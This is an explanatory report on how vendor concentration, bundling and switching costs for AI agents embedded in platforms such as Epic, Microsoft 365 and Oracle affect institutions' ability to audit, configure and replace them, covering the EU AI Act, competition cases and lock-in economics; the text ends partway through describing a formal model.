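# Vendor concentration in embedded AI agents and what it does to institutional oversight

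## Embedded agents and the three powers an institution needs over them

An embedded agent is an AI system that takes actions inside a software product an institution already uses and is supplied by the product's vendor. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, it can look up records, fill in forms, send messages and start the next step of a process, often without a person approving each action. Hospitals, governments, banks and companies now get agents as features of their office suites, patient record systems and finance systems. The institution is responsible for what the agent does, but the vendor decides much of how it works. How far the institution can oversee the agent depends on what the vendor lets it see, set and replace.

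Two American health systems, Advocate Health and ECU Health, are early users of agents that run inside Epic's patient record software. Both built their agents with Agent Factory, Epic's tool for making agents without writing code. At Advocate, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026), one agent reads a patient's history, medications and progress notes and writes a summary for the pharmacist who verifies medication orders. Others take over parts of infusion scheduling and of the messages that patients receive through MyChart, Epic's patient portal. ECU uses one agent to summarise charts for nurses who arrange transfers and another for case managers who plan discharges. When staff found the discharge summaries too long, ECU adjusted the prompt (the agent's written instructions) and satisfaction improved.

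The evidence on results is weak. HLTH credits the transfer agent with saving about 20 hours of chart review a week and repeats ECU's statement that the agent has produced no hallucinations (invented content) since launch. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) attributes the same 20 hours to the discharge summaries, which ECU uses in all nine of its hospitals. Neither account explains how ECU counted the hours or checked for errors.

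Epic's record software is the platform here, the larger product that contains the agent. It is also a system of record, which holds an institution's authoritative data on a subject such as patients, staff or accounts. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) also classes core banking and personnel systems as systems of record, and says institutions tend to buy them because they change slowly, they have to stand up to audit, and a vendor can spread the cost of compliance over many customers.

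The vendor is the company that sells the platform and the agent in it. The model provider makes the AI model the agent runs on, and may be a different company. For instance, Microsoft sells the Copilot assistant with its office suite, and some Copilot agents run on Claude, a model from Anthropic. The buyer is the institution that pays for the platform and answers for the agent's use. The buyer's tenant is its separate area in the vendor's shared cloud service, with its own users, data and settings.

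An agent can reach a tenant without anyone there deciding to acquire it. Microsoft planned to switch Copilot in SharePoint, an assistant for shared document sites, from opt-in to opt-out starting in mid-June 2026. Licensed users would then get it automatically unless an administrator declined it, according to Topedia's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* (2026). Microsoft said existing opt-outs should stand. Defaults matter more as deployments grow, and NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a pilot with 30,000, according to Hale (2026) in *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools*.

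Vendors leave some features off by default. Microsoft ships Scout, an agent that acts for users across its office applications, but an administrator must turn it on and sign an attestation, according to Empowering.Cloud's *Microsoft 365 Change Digest* (2026). Oracle, which sells finance and personnel systems, also ships some features disabled and lets customers decide whether and when to enable them.

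### The layers of an embedded agent

Control over an agent divides along its parts. The table gives the usual position, and products differ in the detail.

| Layer | What it is | Who normally controls it in an embedded agent | Who controls it in an agent the institution builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI system that interprets a request and picks the next step | The vendor, which may offer the buyer a short list | The buyer chooses; the model provider still trains, updates and retires it |
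| Instructions | Written directions on the task and its limits | The vendor writes the core; the buyer may add local text | The buyer |
| Data | The records and documents the agent can read | The vendor sets what is reachable; the buyer narrows it | The buyer, within what each platform opens to outside software |
| Tools | The actions available, such as sending a message or changing a record | The vendor supplies them; the buyer turns some on or off | The buyer builds them; the platform's vendor must grant access |
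| Identity and permissions | The account under which the agent acts, and that account's rights | The buyer assigns rights within the vendor's scheme | The buyer, within the same scheme wherever the agent enters a platform |
| User interface | The screens where staff meet the agent | The vendor | The buyer |
| Logs | The record of prompts, actions and errors | The vendor creates them; the buyer sees what the product and licence expose | The buyer, except for what happens inside the model provider's service |

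Buyers usually have little control over the model. Microsoft at first required customers to connect its Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents to Claude themselves. From 9 December 2026, it is due to turn Claude on by default for Copilot users in the UK (Constantin, 2026, *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*). A buyer that does nothing will then have accepted another model provider. Oracle gives customers more choice, since its tool for building agents supports models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic (TechFinitive, *Oracle overhauls Fusion Cloud suite with AI-first enhancements*).

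The buyer can change instructions more easily, as ECU's quick repair showed. Epic announced that hospitals would be able to give agents local policies and knowledge bases and deploy them on their own timeline, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026).

The vendors' case for integration is strongest on data and permissions. Oracle (2026) says its agentic applications make and execute decisions using the data, approval hierarchies and permissions already in the finance system. An institution therefore does not have to rebuild its payment approval rules in a second product. Microsoft's agent for IT administrators likewise acts with the administrator's existing permissions, and an organisation can block it. However, if an institution has given staff wider access than they need, the agent inherits the excess and can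 use it faster than a person would.

Tools let an AI system act as well as summarise. In *Healthcare AI agents, explained* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic's AI director describes an agent that goes through a patient's chart, finds an overdue vaccination and notifies the patient. In October 2026 Epic launched Connectors, which lets its agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its own software in 2027. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) describes an exchange with developers and policy veterans over which tasks outside software may perform, who controls access and who pays as traffic rises. The answers matter directly to a hospital that builds its own agent, because the agent is of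 little use if it cannot work in the patient record.

An institution's access to logs can depend on its licence. Microsoft (2026) has a preview feature that lets administrators manage agents across several tenants. Managing the agents requires no extra licence, but viewing their risk and activity requires an Agent 365 licence. Other records may not reach the buyer at all. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems slipping out of human control, notes that model telemetry and internal interface logs are often proprietary.

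Building an agent in-house moves several of these layers to the institution, but never all of them. The drug company Sanofi held back from early AI licences because its chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, did not want contracts that would absorb the company's data. It worked with the data company Snowflake and a startup, Elementum, on an internal system called Concierge, which Frenehard wants to handle 80% of the company's IT tickets within two years, according to IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*. Sanofi still depends on outside suppliers and is working out how it would separate from them. Klotz describes such arrangements as hybrids, in which the institution owns the code but relies on someone else's AI infrastructure.

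### Audit, configure, switch

A buyer's oversight of an embedded agent depends on how far it can audit, configure, and switch the agent. Auditing means seeing and testing what the agent does, configuring means setting what it may do, and switching means replacing it.

Buyers commonly hold each of these powers only in part. According to Collab365's *Microsoft adds admin controls for Copilot agents*, administrators of Microsoft's office suite can use one registry to enable, disable, assign, block or remove agents. This power to configure agents has had exceptions. Under a change set out in Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), two of the company's own agents stayed available to every Copilot licence holder even where an administrator had disabled agents in the settings.

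An invented example shows how the powers depend on one another. A council has 4,000 staff and 40 configured agents, meaning agents that its staff have adapted with local instructions, data or permissions. One agent sorts housing repair requests by urgency, and the council checks past cases and finds that it ranks requests in broken English too low. If the council cannot change the instructions or take the agent off the job, it can only write to the vendor and wait. If it can change the instructions but cannot test the results, it will not know whether the new wording fixed the fault or shifted it to other requests. And if the vendor knows that the council cannot leave, the vendor has little reason to hurry when asked for a repair.

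Switching, in turn, depends on the other two powers. The council has to know what its 40 agents do before it can specify replacements, and it needs test cases to tell whether a replacement does the same work. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warns in IT Brew that even models from the same provider may react differently to the same prompt. The software company 6sense keeps a bank of evaluations for its agents. Its product chief, Kimberly Bloomston, says this turns changing a model "from a leap of faith into a regression test", which means rerunning old tests to see whether anything has broken.

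Turning an agent off costs less than replacing it, and many buyers can do it. This works well while the agent is a convenience. Once the council has reorganised its repairs desk around the agent, turning it off means finding people to do the sorting, which costs nearly as much as changing supplier.

A few terms from economics describe the buyer's position:

- A switching cost is everything a buyer must spend or lose to move from one vendor to another, beyond the new vendor's price.
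- Lock-in is the state in which those costs are so high that a buyer stays with a vendor it would otherwise leave.
- Bundling sells products together at one price, as when Oracle includes new agents in the quarterly updates of its cloud applications at no additional charge.
- Tying makes one product available only to those who take another. Oracle has told customers on its older products that the agents are not coming to them, and in Forrester's *Oracle Applications Analyst Summit* its executive Rondy Ng spells out the condition: "To enable this, you have to get to SaaS", meaning the software Oracle runs in its own cloud.
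- An outside option is the best thing a buyer can do if it refuses the vendor's terms, and its value sets the buyer's bargaining power.

### Duties that stay with the buyer

The institution remains legally responsible even when control passes to the vendor. The EU's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a deployer, and the company that puts the system on the market a provider. For an embedded agent, these are normally the buyer and the vendor, so the Act's "provider" is usually not the model provider. Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended use. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. An agent that ranks job applicants would ordinarily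 be high-risk, while one that drafts minutes would not.

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents immediately. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them, and public authorities may not use one that they find missing from the EU database. Much of this is familiar management practice, but regulators can ask for proof. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls for a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route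 and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved.

These duties depend on the deployer having the powers to audit and configure its agent, but they do not grant those powers. Record-keeping is the clearest example. Deployers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A buyer whose vendor holds the logs therefore has a lighter duty but can see less of what its agent does, and Article 26 itself gives it no right to the vendor's copy.

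In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 26, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. The rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, which include medical devices, according to National Law Review. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, which for an embedded agent is mostly the vendor's decision. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Deployers of any kind of AI system must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

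For banks, the Act builds on existing financial supervision. A bank that meets the internal governance rules of EU financial services law counts as having met Article 26's general monitoring duty, and it keeps the agent's logs with the records that law already requires. The German engineering association VDE points out that banks and insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using high-risk AI for credit checks or for pricing life and health insurance. Neither rule exempts a system that came as a feature of the banking platform.

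A buyer that configures a general-purpose agent for a high-risk use, such as screening applicants, takes on more than a deployer's duties, because the Act treats it as the new provider. The original provider must then normally hand over documentation and give technical access for testing. Under the text that the European Union adopted in 2026, however, the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor can put that statement in its standard terms, which would leave the buyer with a provider's obligations but no right under this provision to examine the agent's inner workings.

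## How few vendors supply embedded agents, and how bundling spreads them

A buyer that objects to a vendor's terms can look for another vendor, and its chances depend on how many there are. Economists call a market concentrated when a few companies make most of the sales. The simplest measure is market share, one company's percentage of a market's sales or users. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) describes the whole market in one number. It squares each company's percentage share and adds up the squares:

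HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is close to zero when thousands of small companies compete and reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. Squaring the market shares gives large companies extra weight. Four companies with 25% each produce an index of 2,500. If one of them grew to 70% and the other three shrank to 10% each, the index would rise to 5,200, although buyers could still choose among four companies. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

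A vendor's market share depends on whether one counts revenue or usage. The *Investigation Notice* published in May 2026 by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, reports that Windows Server took 70–80% of server operating system revenue in 2023. Microsoft (2026) replied that Linux, a rival system, runs on more than two-thirds of customers' processor cores in Microsoft's own cloud. Both figures can be right because many organisations run Linux without paying a licence fee, which makes its share of usage larger than its share of revenue.

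The number of vendors supplying embedded agents also depends on whether one counts platform vendors or model providers. A buyer with Microsoft's office suite and Oracle's finance system has two platform vendors, but the agents in both can run on Anthropic's Claude, so a fault in that model could affect both systems. Conversely, a platform vendor can offer models from several companies and still be the only vendor the buyer deals with. Concentration among model providers therefore matters most for shared faults, while concentration among platform vendors matters more for oversight because they decide what a buyer can see and change.

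### The platform layer

Microsoft is the vendor with the most evidence available. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) proposes designating it as having "strategic market status" and gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. The table shows Microsoft's shares as the CMA reports them, in ranges that keep the exact figures confidential. The rows on cloud-based applications and communication tools come from the European Commission's preliminary findings in its Microsoft Teams case.

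| Product | Period and measure | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|
| Office productivity suites | Worldwide, 2022, on a range of measures | 80–90% |
| Cloud-based productivity applications for professional use | Worldwide, since at least 2017 | More than 70–80% |
| Communication and collaboration tools, such as Teams | Worldwide, 2019 to 2023 | Over 60–70% |
| Personal computer operating systems | Worldwide, 2023 | 90–100% |
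| Relational databases | 2019 to 2023, all measures | Between 20–30% and 30–40% |

The CMA also estimates that 20 to 30 million people in UK organisations used Microsoft's productivity software in the 2025 financial year. It gave a lower figure, "more than 15 million commercial users", when it announced its investigation, but the higher estimate is the better guide because it rests on data from Microsoft. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) reports that by October the CMA was counting more than one million UK businesses and public bodies among the software's customers. These counts measure reach, not market share, because someone who uses Word may also use a rival's product.

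In its response to the CMA, a Microsoft competitor (Anonymous Provider of AI Services, 2026) cited another estimate, from the research firm Gartner, that Microsoft 365 has 77% of the market for cloud-based enterprise productivity software. Microsoft's share alone adds 77², or 5,929, to the index. The total would be 6,458 if one rival held the remaining 23%, and 5,952 if 23 rivals held 1% each. Either way, the index is more than three times the American threshold. The competitor also put the UK public sector's spending on Microsoft licences at £1.9 billion in 2024/25 and cited a council report that 98% of English councils use Microsoft as their standard. It has an interest in showing that Microsoft is dominant, but the market share it cited is close to the two regulators' figures.

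Microsoft has the opposite interest, and disputes that any of this amounts to entrenched power. It lists Google Workspace, Zoho, LibreOffice and others as competing suites, and says customers combine suppliers freely. As evidence, it cites the identity software company Okta, 48% of whose customers use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. But Okta's customers are unusual, because they have already chosen a specialist over Microsoft's own identity product. The figure also does not measure how much customers use each suite, so an organisation with Microsoft on 3,900 desks and Google on 100 would count as a user of both.

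These shares do not apply to the systems that hold customer, finance and staff records or run internal workflows. Salesforce, SAP, Oracle, Workday and ServiceNow are major suppliers of those systems, and a company choosing a new one may have several real candidates. But market share describes the choice before purchase. Once a company runs its accounts on one vendor's system, only that vendor can supply embedded agents for them. Hospitals are in the same position with the vendor of their patient records system. The alternatives are an outside agent, if the platform allows one, or no agent.

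### The model layer

Several large companies compete to supply the models. Microsoft told the CMA that in 2026 ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users and Google's Gemini more than 900 million monthly users. It also said that Claude was making progress mainly with businesses. Both figures include consumers and they cover different periods, so they cannot be used to calculate shares of the business market. They show, however, that no model provider holds a position like Microsoft's in office suites.

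Company reports show roughly which AI suppliers businesses depend on. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify mentions of AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies. Among the reports published in 2025, 98 named Microsoft as an AI vendor, 47 Google, 42 Amazon and 38 OpenAI. Many less common providers were named across 154 reports, and 65 reports indicated reliance on an outside provider without naming it. About 300 reports mentioned a vendor, and Microsoft appeared in roughly a third of them.

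An index calculated from these counts would be meaningless. One report can name several vendors, and the 1,561 reports for 2025 came from only 884 companies, some of which filed the same report in two formats. When the researchers checked the classifier against hand-labelled passages, a third of the vendor mentions it had marked were wrong. Only 19.2% of the 2025 reports mention a vendor, and a company that names none may still depend on one.

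The counts also mix the two layers. A company that names Microsoft may be using Copilot with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic underneath, and its report doesn't have to name the model provider. The ranking is consistent with Microsoft being the most common route by which AI reaches large UK companies, but it doesn't show whose models those companies are using. Few boards discuss this dependence in their reports. Jaworski and Sutton found that 12.2% of the 2025 reports mentioned AI risks from third parties or supply chains, up from 0.3% in 2020.

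### How bundling spreads an agent

A vendor with a large installed base can spread an agent by adding it to software that customers already pay for. In a hypothetical example, a council's office suite now includes an agent worth €8 per user per month to the council. A rival's agent is better, worth €12, but costs €10. The embedded agent adds nothing to the bill, so the council keeps it and gains €8, when buying the rival's would gain it only €2. If the vendor charged €8 less for the suite without the agent, the embedded agent would bring no net gain, and the council would buy the rival's.

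Whether the bundle harms the council depends on what the embedded agent costs to supply. If it costs almost nothing, the council gets a useful tool cheaply, and paying €10 for a rival worth only €4 more would be a poor deal. But if the vendor spends €8 on the agent and recovers it through the price of the suite, every customer pays for the agent, even those who want a different one. A buyer that sees only the price of the suite cannot tell which case applies.

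Microsoft's Copilot shows how a vendor can introduce an agent in stages. The first is Copilot Chat, a version that draws on the web. Microsoft includes it at no additional cost with the vast majority of its enterprise licences, according to the anonymous provider, so staff can start using it without the institution buying anything more.

The same competitor also says that Microsoft places Copilot inside Teams meetings and across the Office applications, and that outside companies can build add-ons but cannot match Copilot's visibility or become the default. The CMA has not decided whether such practices call for action. But its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026), which invited comments on the case, explains why defaults could matter more for AI than for older software. Features that learn from use become more valuable the longer people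 use them, so an early lead that began with a default setting can become a real difference in quality.

The paid upgrade, a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, lets the assistant answer from the organisation's own emails, documents and meetings, which the free version does not. The anonymous provider calls the free version a "funnel" towards the paid one. Microsoft describes Copilot as an optional paid add-on and says administrators control its deployment. Both descriptions can be true. Organisations can decline the upgrade, but Microsoft offers it to staff who already know the product, while a competitor has to introduce its product first.

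In the last stage, the extra product becomes part of a more expensive suite, and customers no longer decide on it separately. Microsoft has already done this with security software. Its widely used E3 and E5 suites include versions of Defender, Intune and Entra ID, which detect threats, manage devices and control who can log in. Large customers typically buy through an Enterprise Agreement, a three-year volume contract with discounts for taking a range of products. The CMA is examining whether AI tools could be added to existing bundles in the same way. An institution would then decide on its agent along with its email, word processing and security software, once every three years.

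Oracle includes its agents with its cloud applications, so customers don't start on a free tier and then pay to upgrade. This also gives customers on its older products a reason to move to the cloud.

Bundling weakens oversight partly because the institution no longer makes a separate purchase. When an institution buys an agent on its own, it can write a specification, ask for a trial and compare the access to logs that different vendors offer. An agent that arrives under an existing licence may skip all of these steps, and the institution has already agreed to the terms. The institution can still leave the agent off if the product allows this. But doing so saves no money, so managers have little bargaining power when they ask for better terms.

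### The Microsoft Teams case

Before Copilot, Microsoft bundled Teams, its tool for messaging, calls and video meetings, in a similar way, and the European Commission investigated at length. Microsoft says it had built communication tools into its suites since Office Communicator in 2007. It included Teams by default in Office 365 and Microsoft 365 from launch. The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023 after a complaint from Slack, a competing messaging service now owned by Salesforce, and another in June 2024 after a complaint from the German video conferencing company alfaview.

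The European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* sets out its preliminary view that Microsoft held a dominant position in cloud-based productivity applications and had been tying Teams to them since at least April 2019. The tying gave Teams a distribution advantage, and limits on how well rival tools worked with Microsoft applications such as Outlook and Word reinforced it. Microsoft began selling some suites without Teams in 2023, but the Commission considered the change insufficient.

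In its September 2025 decision, the Commission also explained why the availability of alternatives did not solve the problem. Customers could install Slack alongside Teams, and some did. But in passages quoted by the anonymous provider, the Commission found that most customers settle on one product over time, though they may keep a rival product for some needs. Teams was already installed and seemed to be free, so customers were likely to choose it and avoid paying for a second subscription. In another passage, quoted by the CMA, the Commission also considered customers unlikely to switch to a competitor that could not connect with Microsoft's other products as well as Teams did.

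According to the Commission, rivals not only lost sales but also limited their investment and gave up parts of the market, which left customers with less choice and Microsoft with less pressure to improve Teams. The tie also protected Microsoft's core applications, because a company selling a messaging tool could later grow into a competitor for the whole suite. Microsoft disagreed with the preliminary conclusions, and no court has tested them. The case ended with binding commitments from Microsoft and no finding that it broke the law.

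Microsoft's commitments have four main parts:

- It must offer suites without Teams at a lower price, and may not give larger percentage discounts on suites that include Teams.
- Customers in the European Economic Area with long-term licences can move to a suite without Teams.
- Competing communication tools get effective interoperability with certain Microsoft products, and their makers can embed the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint.
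- Customers in the area can extract their Teams messages for use in another product.

The Commission consulted competitors and customers on a first version of Microsoft's commitments in May and June 2025. Microsoft then widened the price gap by 50% for some suites, and both complainants withdrew. The pricing commitments last seven years, and those on interoperability and data last ten. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and disputes with other companies can go to fast-track arbitration. If Microsoft breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover without having to prove the original infringement. As the anonymous provider notes, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013 for failing to honour an earlier commitment to offer users a choice of web browser.

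The price gaps took effect on 1 November 2025. Microsoft set the minimum difference between suites with and without Teams at €8 per user per month for E3 and E5, €3 for Office 365 E1 and Business Standard and Premium, €1.50 for Business Basic, and €1 for F3, the suite for frontline workers. Customers saved nothing by forgoing Teams when it came with the suite regardless. With the price gaps, a council with 4,000 staff on E3 would save at least €384,000 a year before discounts, which it could spend on a rival product.

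Teams bought on its own must cost at least as much as the price difference between the suites with and without it. Otherwise, Microsoft could have sold the cheaper suite and added Teams for a token sum, and rivals would again have faced a price near zero. But the commitments fix only the difference between the two suite prices, so Microsoft can still raise both. They also allow the bundle to continue, and new customers worldwide can again buy enterprise suites that include Teams, an option Microsoft had withdrawn for a time.

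Microsoft's commitments on Teams concern customers in the European Economic Area, but the company decided to apply the same options and prices worldwide (Microsoft, 2025). It does so voluntarily in the UK, where the CMA notes that nobody can enforce it. Because the commitments cover only Teams, they do not oblige Microsoft to offer any suite at a lower price without Copilot.

Teams is a good guide to how an agent spreads, because the same vendor is using the same installed base and again starting with a free product. It is a weaker guide to the outcome, because staff across an organisation need a shared messaging tool to reach each other, whereas legal and finance teams can use different agents without much trouble. However, an agent needs far more access to an organisation's data than a chat tool does, which favours the vendor that already holds the data. The delay in the Teams case should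 worry buyers either way. More than six years passed between the start of the conduct, as the Commission dated it, and the binding remedy, and by then Microsoft had held over 60% of the market for years.

### The case for integration

Bundling can benefit buyers. Microsoft argues that suites are an efficient response to customers with different needs, and that small businesses and public bodies with few technical staff have good reason to prefer one trusted supplier. Such a buyer has one contract to negotiate, one set of accounts to manage and one company to call when something fails. The CMA recognises that integrating security software can reduce administrative work and give a single view of threats across devices. It also accepts more generally that bundles can bring customers discounts and convenience. Bundling can also help with oversight, since a council with two IT staff may keep better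 control of one vendor's agents, managed from one screen, than of six products from six companies.

Microsoft also argues that software companies compete by adding features to existing products, and that Google, Amazon and Salesforce are doing the same with AI. Customers can run Slack, Okta or Dropbox alongside its suite, and Microsoft cites the growth of such specialists as proof that they do. Slack is an awkward example because it brought the complaint about Teams. Okta and Dropbox show that a specialist can survive alongside a bundle, at least where customers consider its product clearly better and will pay extra for it.

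The efficiency argument for bundling is strongest for technical integration, such as letting an agent use the permissions already set in the platform. A vendor could integrate an agent this way and still price it separately and let customers choose whether to switch it on. Selling it separately adds billing, support and negotiation costs, but the Teams commitments suggest that a large vendor can bear them.

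The savings also may not reach the buyer. The CMA estimates that Microsoft earned substantial profits from its business software in every financial year from 2021 to 2025. In the segment that includes Office, its returns were above its cost of capital. The regulator takes this as a sign that customers have limited ability to negotiate lower prices. High profits can also come from a better product, so this evidence is not conclusive, but it counts against the idea that competition forces Microsoft to pass its savings on.

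The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes the designation on wider grounds. In its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), ITIF argues that Copilot has strong competitors in Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, that Google Workspace has long been gaining market share, and that AI start-ups are producing new tools for documents, spreadsheets and slides. It gives no figures for Google's gains. ITIF also sees the Teams remedy as proof that ordinary competition law can deal with tying, and says that neither the UK nor the EU before Brexit had brought a significant case of this kind against Microsoft for decades. The 2013 browser fine is hard to reconcile with the claim about past cases. The Teams case does support ITIF's view that existing law can produce a detailed remedy, although the process was slow.

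Microsoft and ITIF have a stronger case when they say that AI is changing quickly. The cost of a given level of model performance has fallen steeply, so a start-up can now build an agent on a rented model for a small fraction of the earlier price. A vendor that relies on an outdated model risks falling behind.

Competition among models puts less pressure on the platform beneath them than on the models themselves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called the data underneath Microsoft 365 the most important database in any company that uses Microsoft. A cheaper model does not give a start-up access to that data. The CMA expects Microsoft's customer base to leave it well placed as AI spreads. Cheaper models also lower a vendor's cost of giving an agent away. A start-up that cuts its price from €10 to €2 still has to persuade buyers to pay for something their office suite appears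 to include for free.

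## How switching costs weaken a buyer's bargaining power and its monitoring

An institution that has built its work around an embedded agent would have to pay switching costs on top of a new vendor's price. Suppose changing vendors would cost the council with 4,000 staff and 40 configured agents £1.5 million for work such as rebuilding the agents and retraining staff. If its current vendor charges slightly more than a rival would, the council will stay, because leaving would cost more than it saved. The current vendor can therefore charge a premium, up to a limit set by the switching cost.

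### The premium a locked-in buyer will pay

The council would pay the switching cost at once but pays the premium year by year, so it has to compare the two in today's money. A pound due next year is worth less than a pound now, because the council could earn interest in the meantime. Over a three-year contract, the council is indifferent between staying and leaving when

S = P/(1 + r) + P/(1 + r)² + P/(1 + r)³

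where S is the switching cost, P the yearly premium and r the interest rate. With S at £1.5 million and r at 5%, P is about £551,000. The three payments are worth roughly £525,000, £500,000 and £476,000 today. The council would thus tolerate paying about £138 more per member of staff each year for a product no better than the rival's. The Tuck School of Business gives a smaller case of the same rule: if changing telephone carriers costs a customer $100, the current carrier can charge future premiums with a present value of up to $99.

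The vendor may have to settle for less than £551,000, because it does not know exactly what a move would cost the council and will lose the customer if it guesses too high. A rival might also pay for the move. *Switching Costs* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) models internet providers that give each new customer a discount equal to the switching cost and recover it through a small permanent mark-up. Similarly, a rival could offer the council £1.5 million up front and recover it at about £71,000 a year, provided the council stayed indefinitely. The current vendor could then charge no more than £71,000 a year above cost.

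Few rivals may be willing to make that offer, since it would take decades to pay off. In *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (1988), Farrell and Shapiro modeled two competing companies and found that the one with existing customers typically concentrates on serving them and leaves new buyers to its rival. In that case, neither company competes for an institution that already has a platform.

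### Bargains first, higher prices later

Vendors compete hard to win customers because they can raise prices once those customers are locked in, a pattern economists call "invest then harvest". Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, set out its simplest version, in which two identical vendors compete for one customer over two periods. In the second period, the vendor that made the first sale can charge its cost plus the switching cost. Both vendors foresee this profit, so they cut their opening prices by the amount of this profit to win the first sale.

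If serving the council costs a vendor £4 million a term, the council pays £2.5 million for the first contract and £5.5 million for the second. Ignoring interest, the £8 million total equals the cost of supplying both terms. The council has lost nothing through lock-in, and a vendor can fairly cite this result when a customer complains about a renewal price.

The result is fragile, however. Farrell and Klemperer note that vendors may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, and they judge that switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than to lower them. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) showed that vendors can end up charging locked-in customers cartel prices without colluding. Switching costs can also weaken early competition. According to *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987), buyers who look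 ahead know that a vendor with a large market share will charge more later, so they respond less to its opening discount.

Embedded agents weaken the buyer's protection further. The council received any opening discount when it chose its office suite, perhaps years before the suite included an agent, so the discount could reflect only the profits vendors expected at the time. Vendors do not compete for the council again when the agent arrives under the existing licence, yet every agent that staff configure adds to the council's switching costs.

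A buyer's bargaining power is therefore greatest just before it signs. After signing, the council would have to pay £1.5 million more to take the same rival offer. Farrell and Klemperer cite Oliver Williamson's term for this change, the "fundamental transformation", in which the winner of a bidding contest gains a lasting advantage over the losers. In his lecture slides *Managing Lock-In*, Varian (1998) advises buyers to bargain before they are locked in and to beware of contracts that cover only part of what they will need. He also advises them to convince vendors that their switching costs will be high, because a customer who will find it hard to leave is worth more to the vendor and can ask for more in return.

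A vendor can also profit from lock-in by letting quality slip. Farrell and Klemperer point out that fixing the price does not easily solve this if the contract cannot also fix the quality. Much of an agent's quality is hard to prove to a court, including how well it handles unusual cases and how quickly the vendor repairs it. Farrell and Shapiro studied sellers whose quality no third party can verify in *Optimal Contracts with Lock-In* (1989). In their model, if the seller cannot observe what the buyer spent on getting started, quality can be too low without any buyer leaving.

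High prices and poor service can together cost the council up to £1.5 million before the vendor risks losing the contract. A vendor that already charges the full £551,000 premium cannot also neglect repairs without taking that risk. But a vendor that charges less could go a long time without fixing the housing agent, which ranks requests in broken English too low. Tenants would bear much of that harm, and the council might never count it.

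### A model of lock-in and oversight

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of how lock-in affects harm. It has a vendor, a buyer and a regulator, and it runs in four steps:

1. Public rules and market conditions fix the minimum auditability that procurement demands, the penalties for harm, the strength of independent audits and the degree of lock-in.
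2. The vendor chooses how auditable to make its AI system and how much to do to reduce harm.
3. The buyer sees both choices. It adopts the system only if auditability reaches the minimum, and then decides how much to monitor.
4. Harm either occurs or does not. If there is usable evidence of it, the regulator can penalise the vendor and the buyer can recover part of its loss.

The probability of harm is θ − e, where θ is the risk if the vendor does nothing and e is its harm reduction. The probability of usable evidence is

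p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where t is auditability, m is the buyer's monitoring, and α and β measure how much each contributes. More of either produces more evidence, but with diminishing returns.

In the model, lock-in reduces the buyer's recourse, which is the share of its loss that it can recover once it has evidence. A buyer that could leave freely would recover a share δ. A locked-in buyer recovers only δ/(1 + s), where s represents switching costs, because its threat to leave is less credible. It keeps half of its recourse at s = 1 and a tenth at s = 9. Since s has no unit, the council's £1.5 million does not correspond to any particular value of s.

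The buyer adds monitoring until a little more would cost as much as the extra recovery it brings. If lock-in cuts the recovery to a tenth, much less monitoring is worth paying for.

The vendor weighs its costs against expected penalties of λF × (θ − e) × (p + Δ), where λF is the scale of the penalties and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits. When the buyer monitors less, there is less evidence, so a penalty is less likely and the vendor has less reason to reduce harm.

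The vendor supplies exactly the auditability that procurement requires. It can't sell a system that falls below this minimum, and exceeding it costs money and makes harm easier to prove without winning any extra sales. The buyer monitors slightly less when the system is more auditable, but the total amount of evidence still rises.

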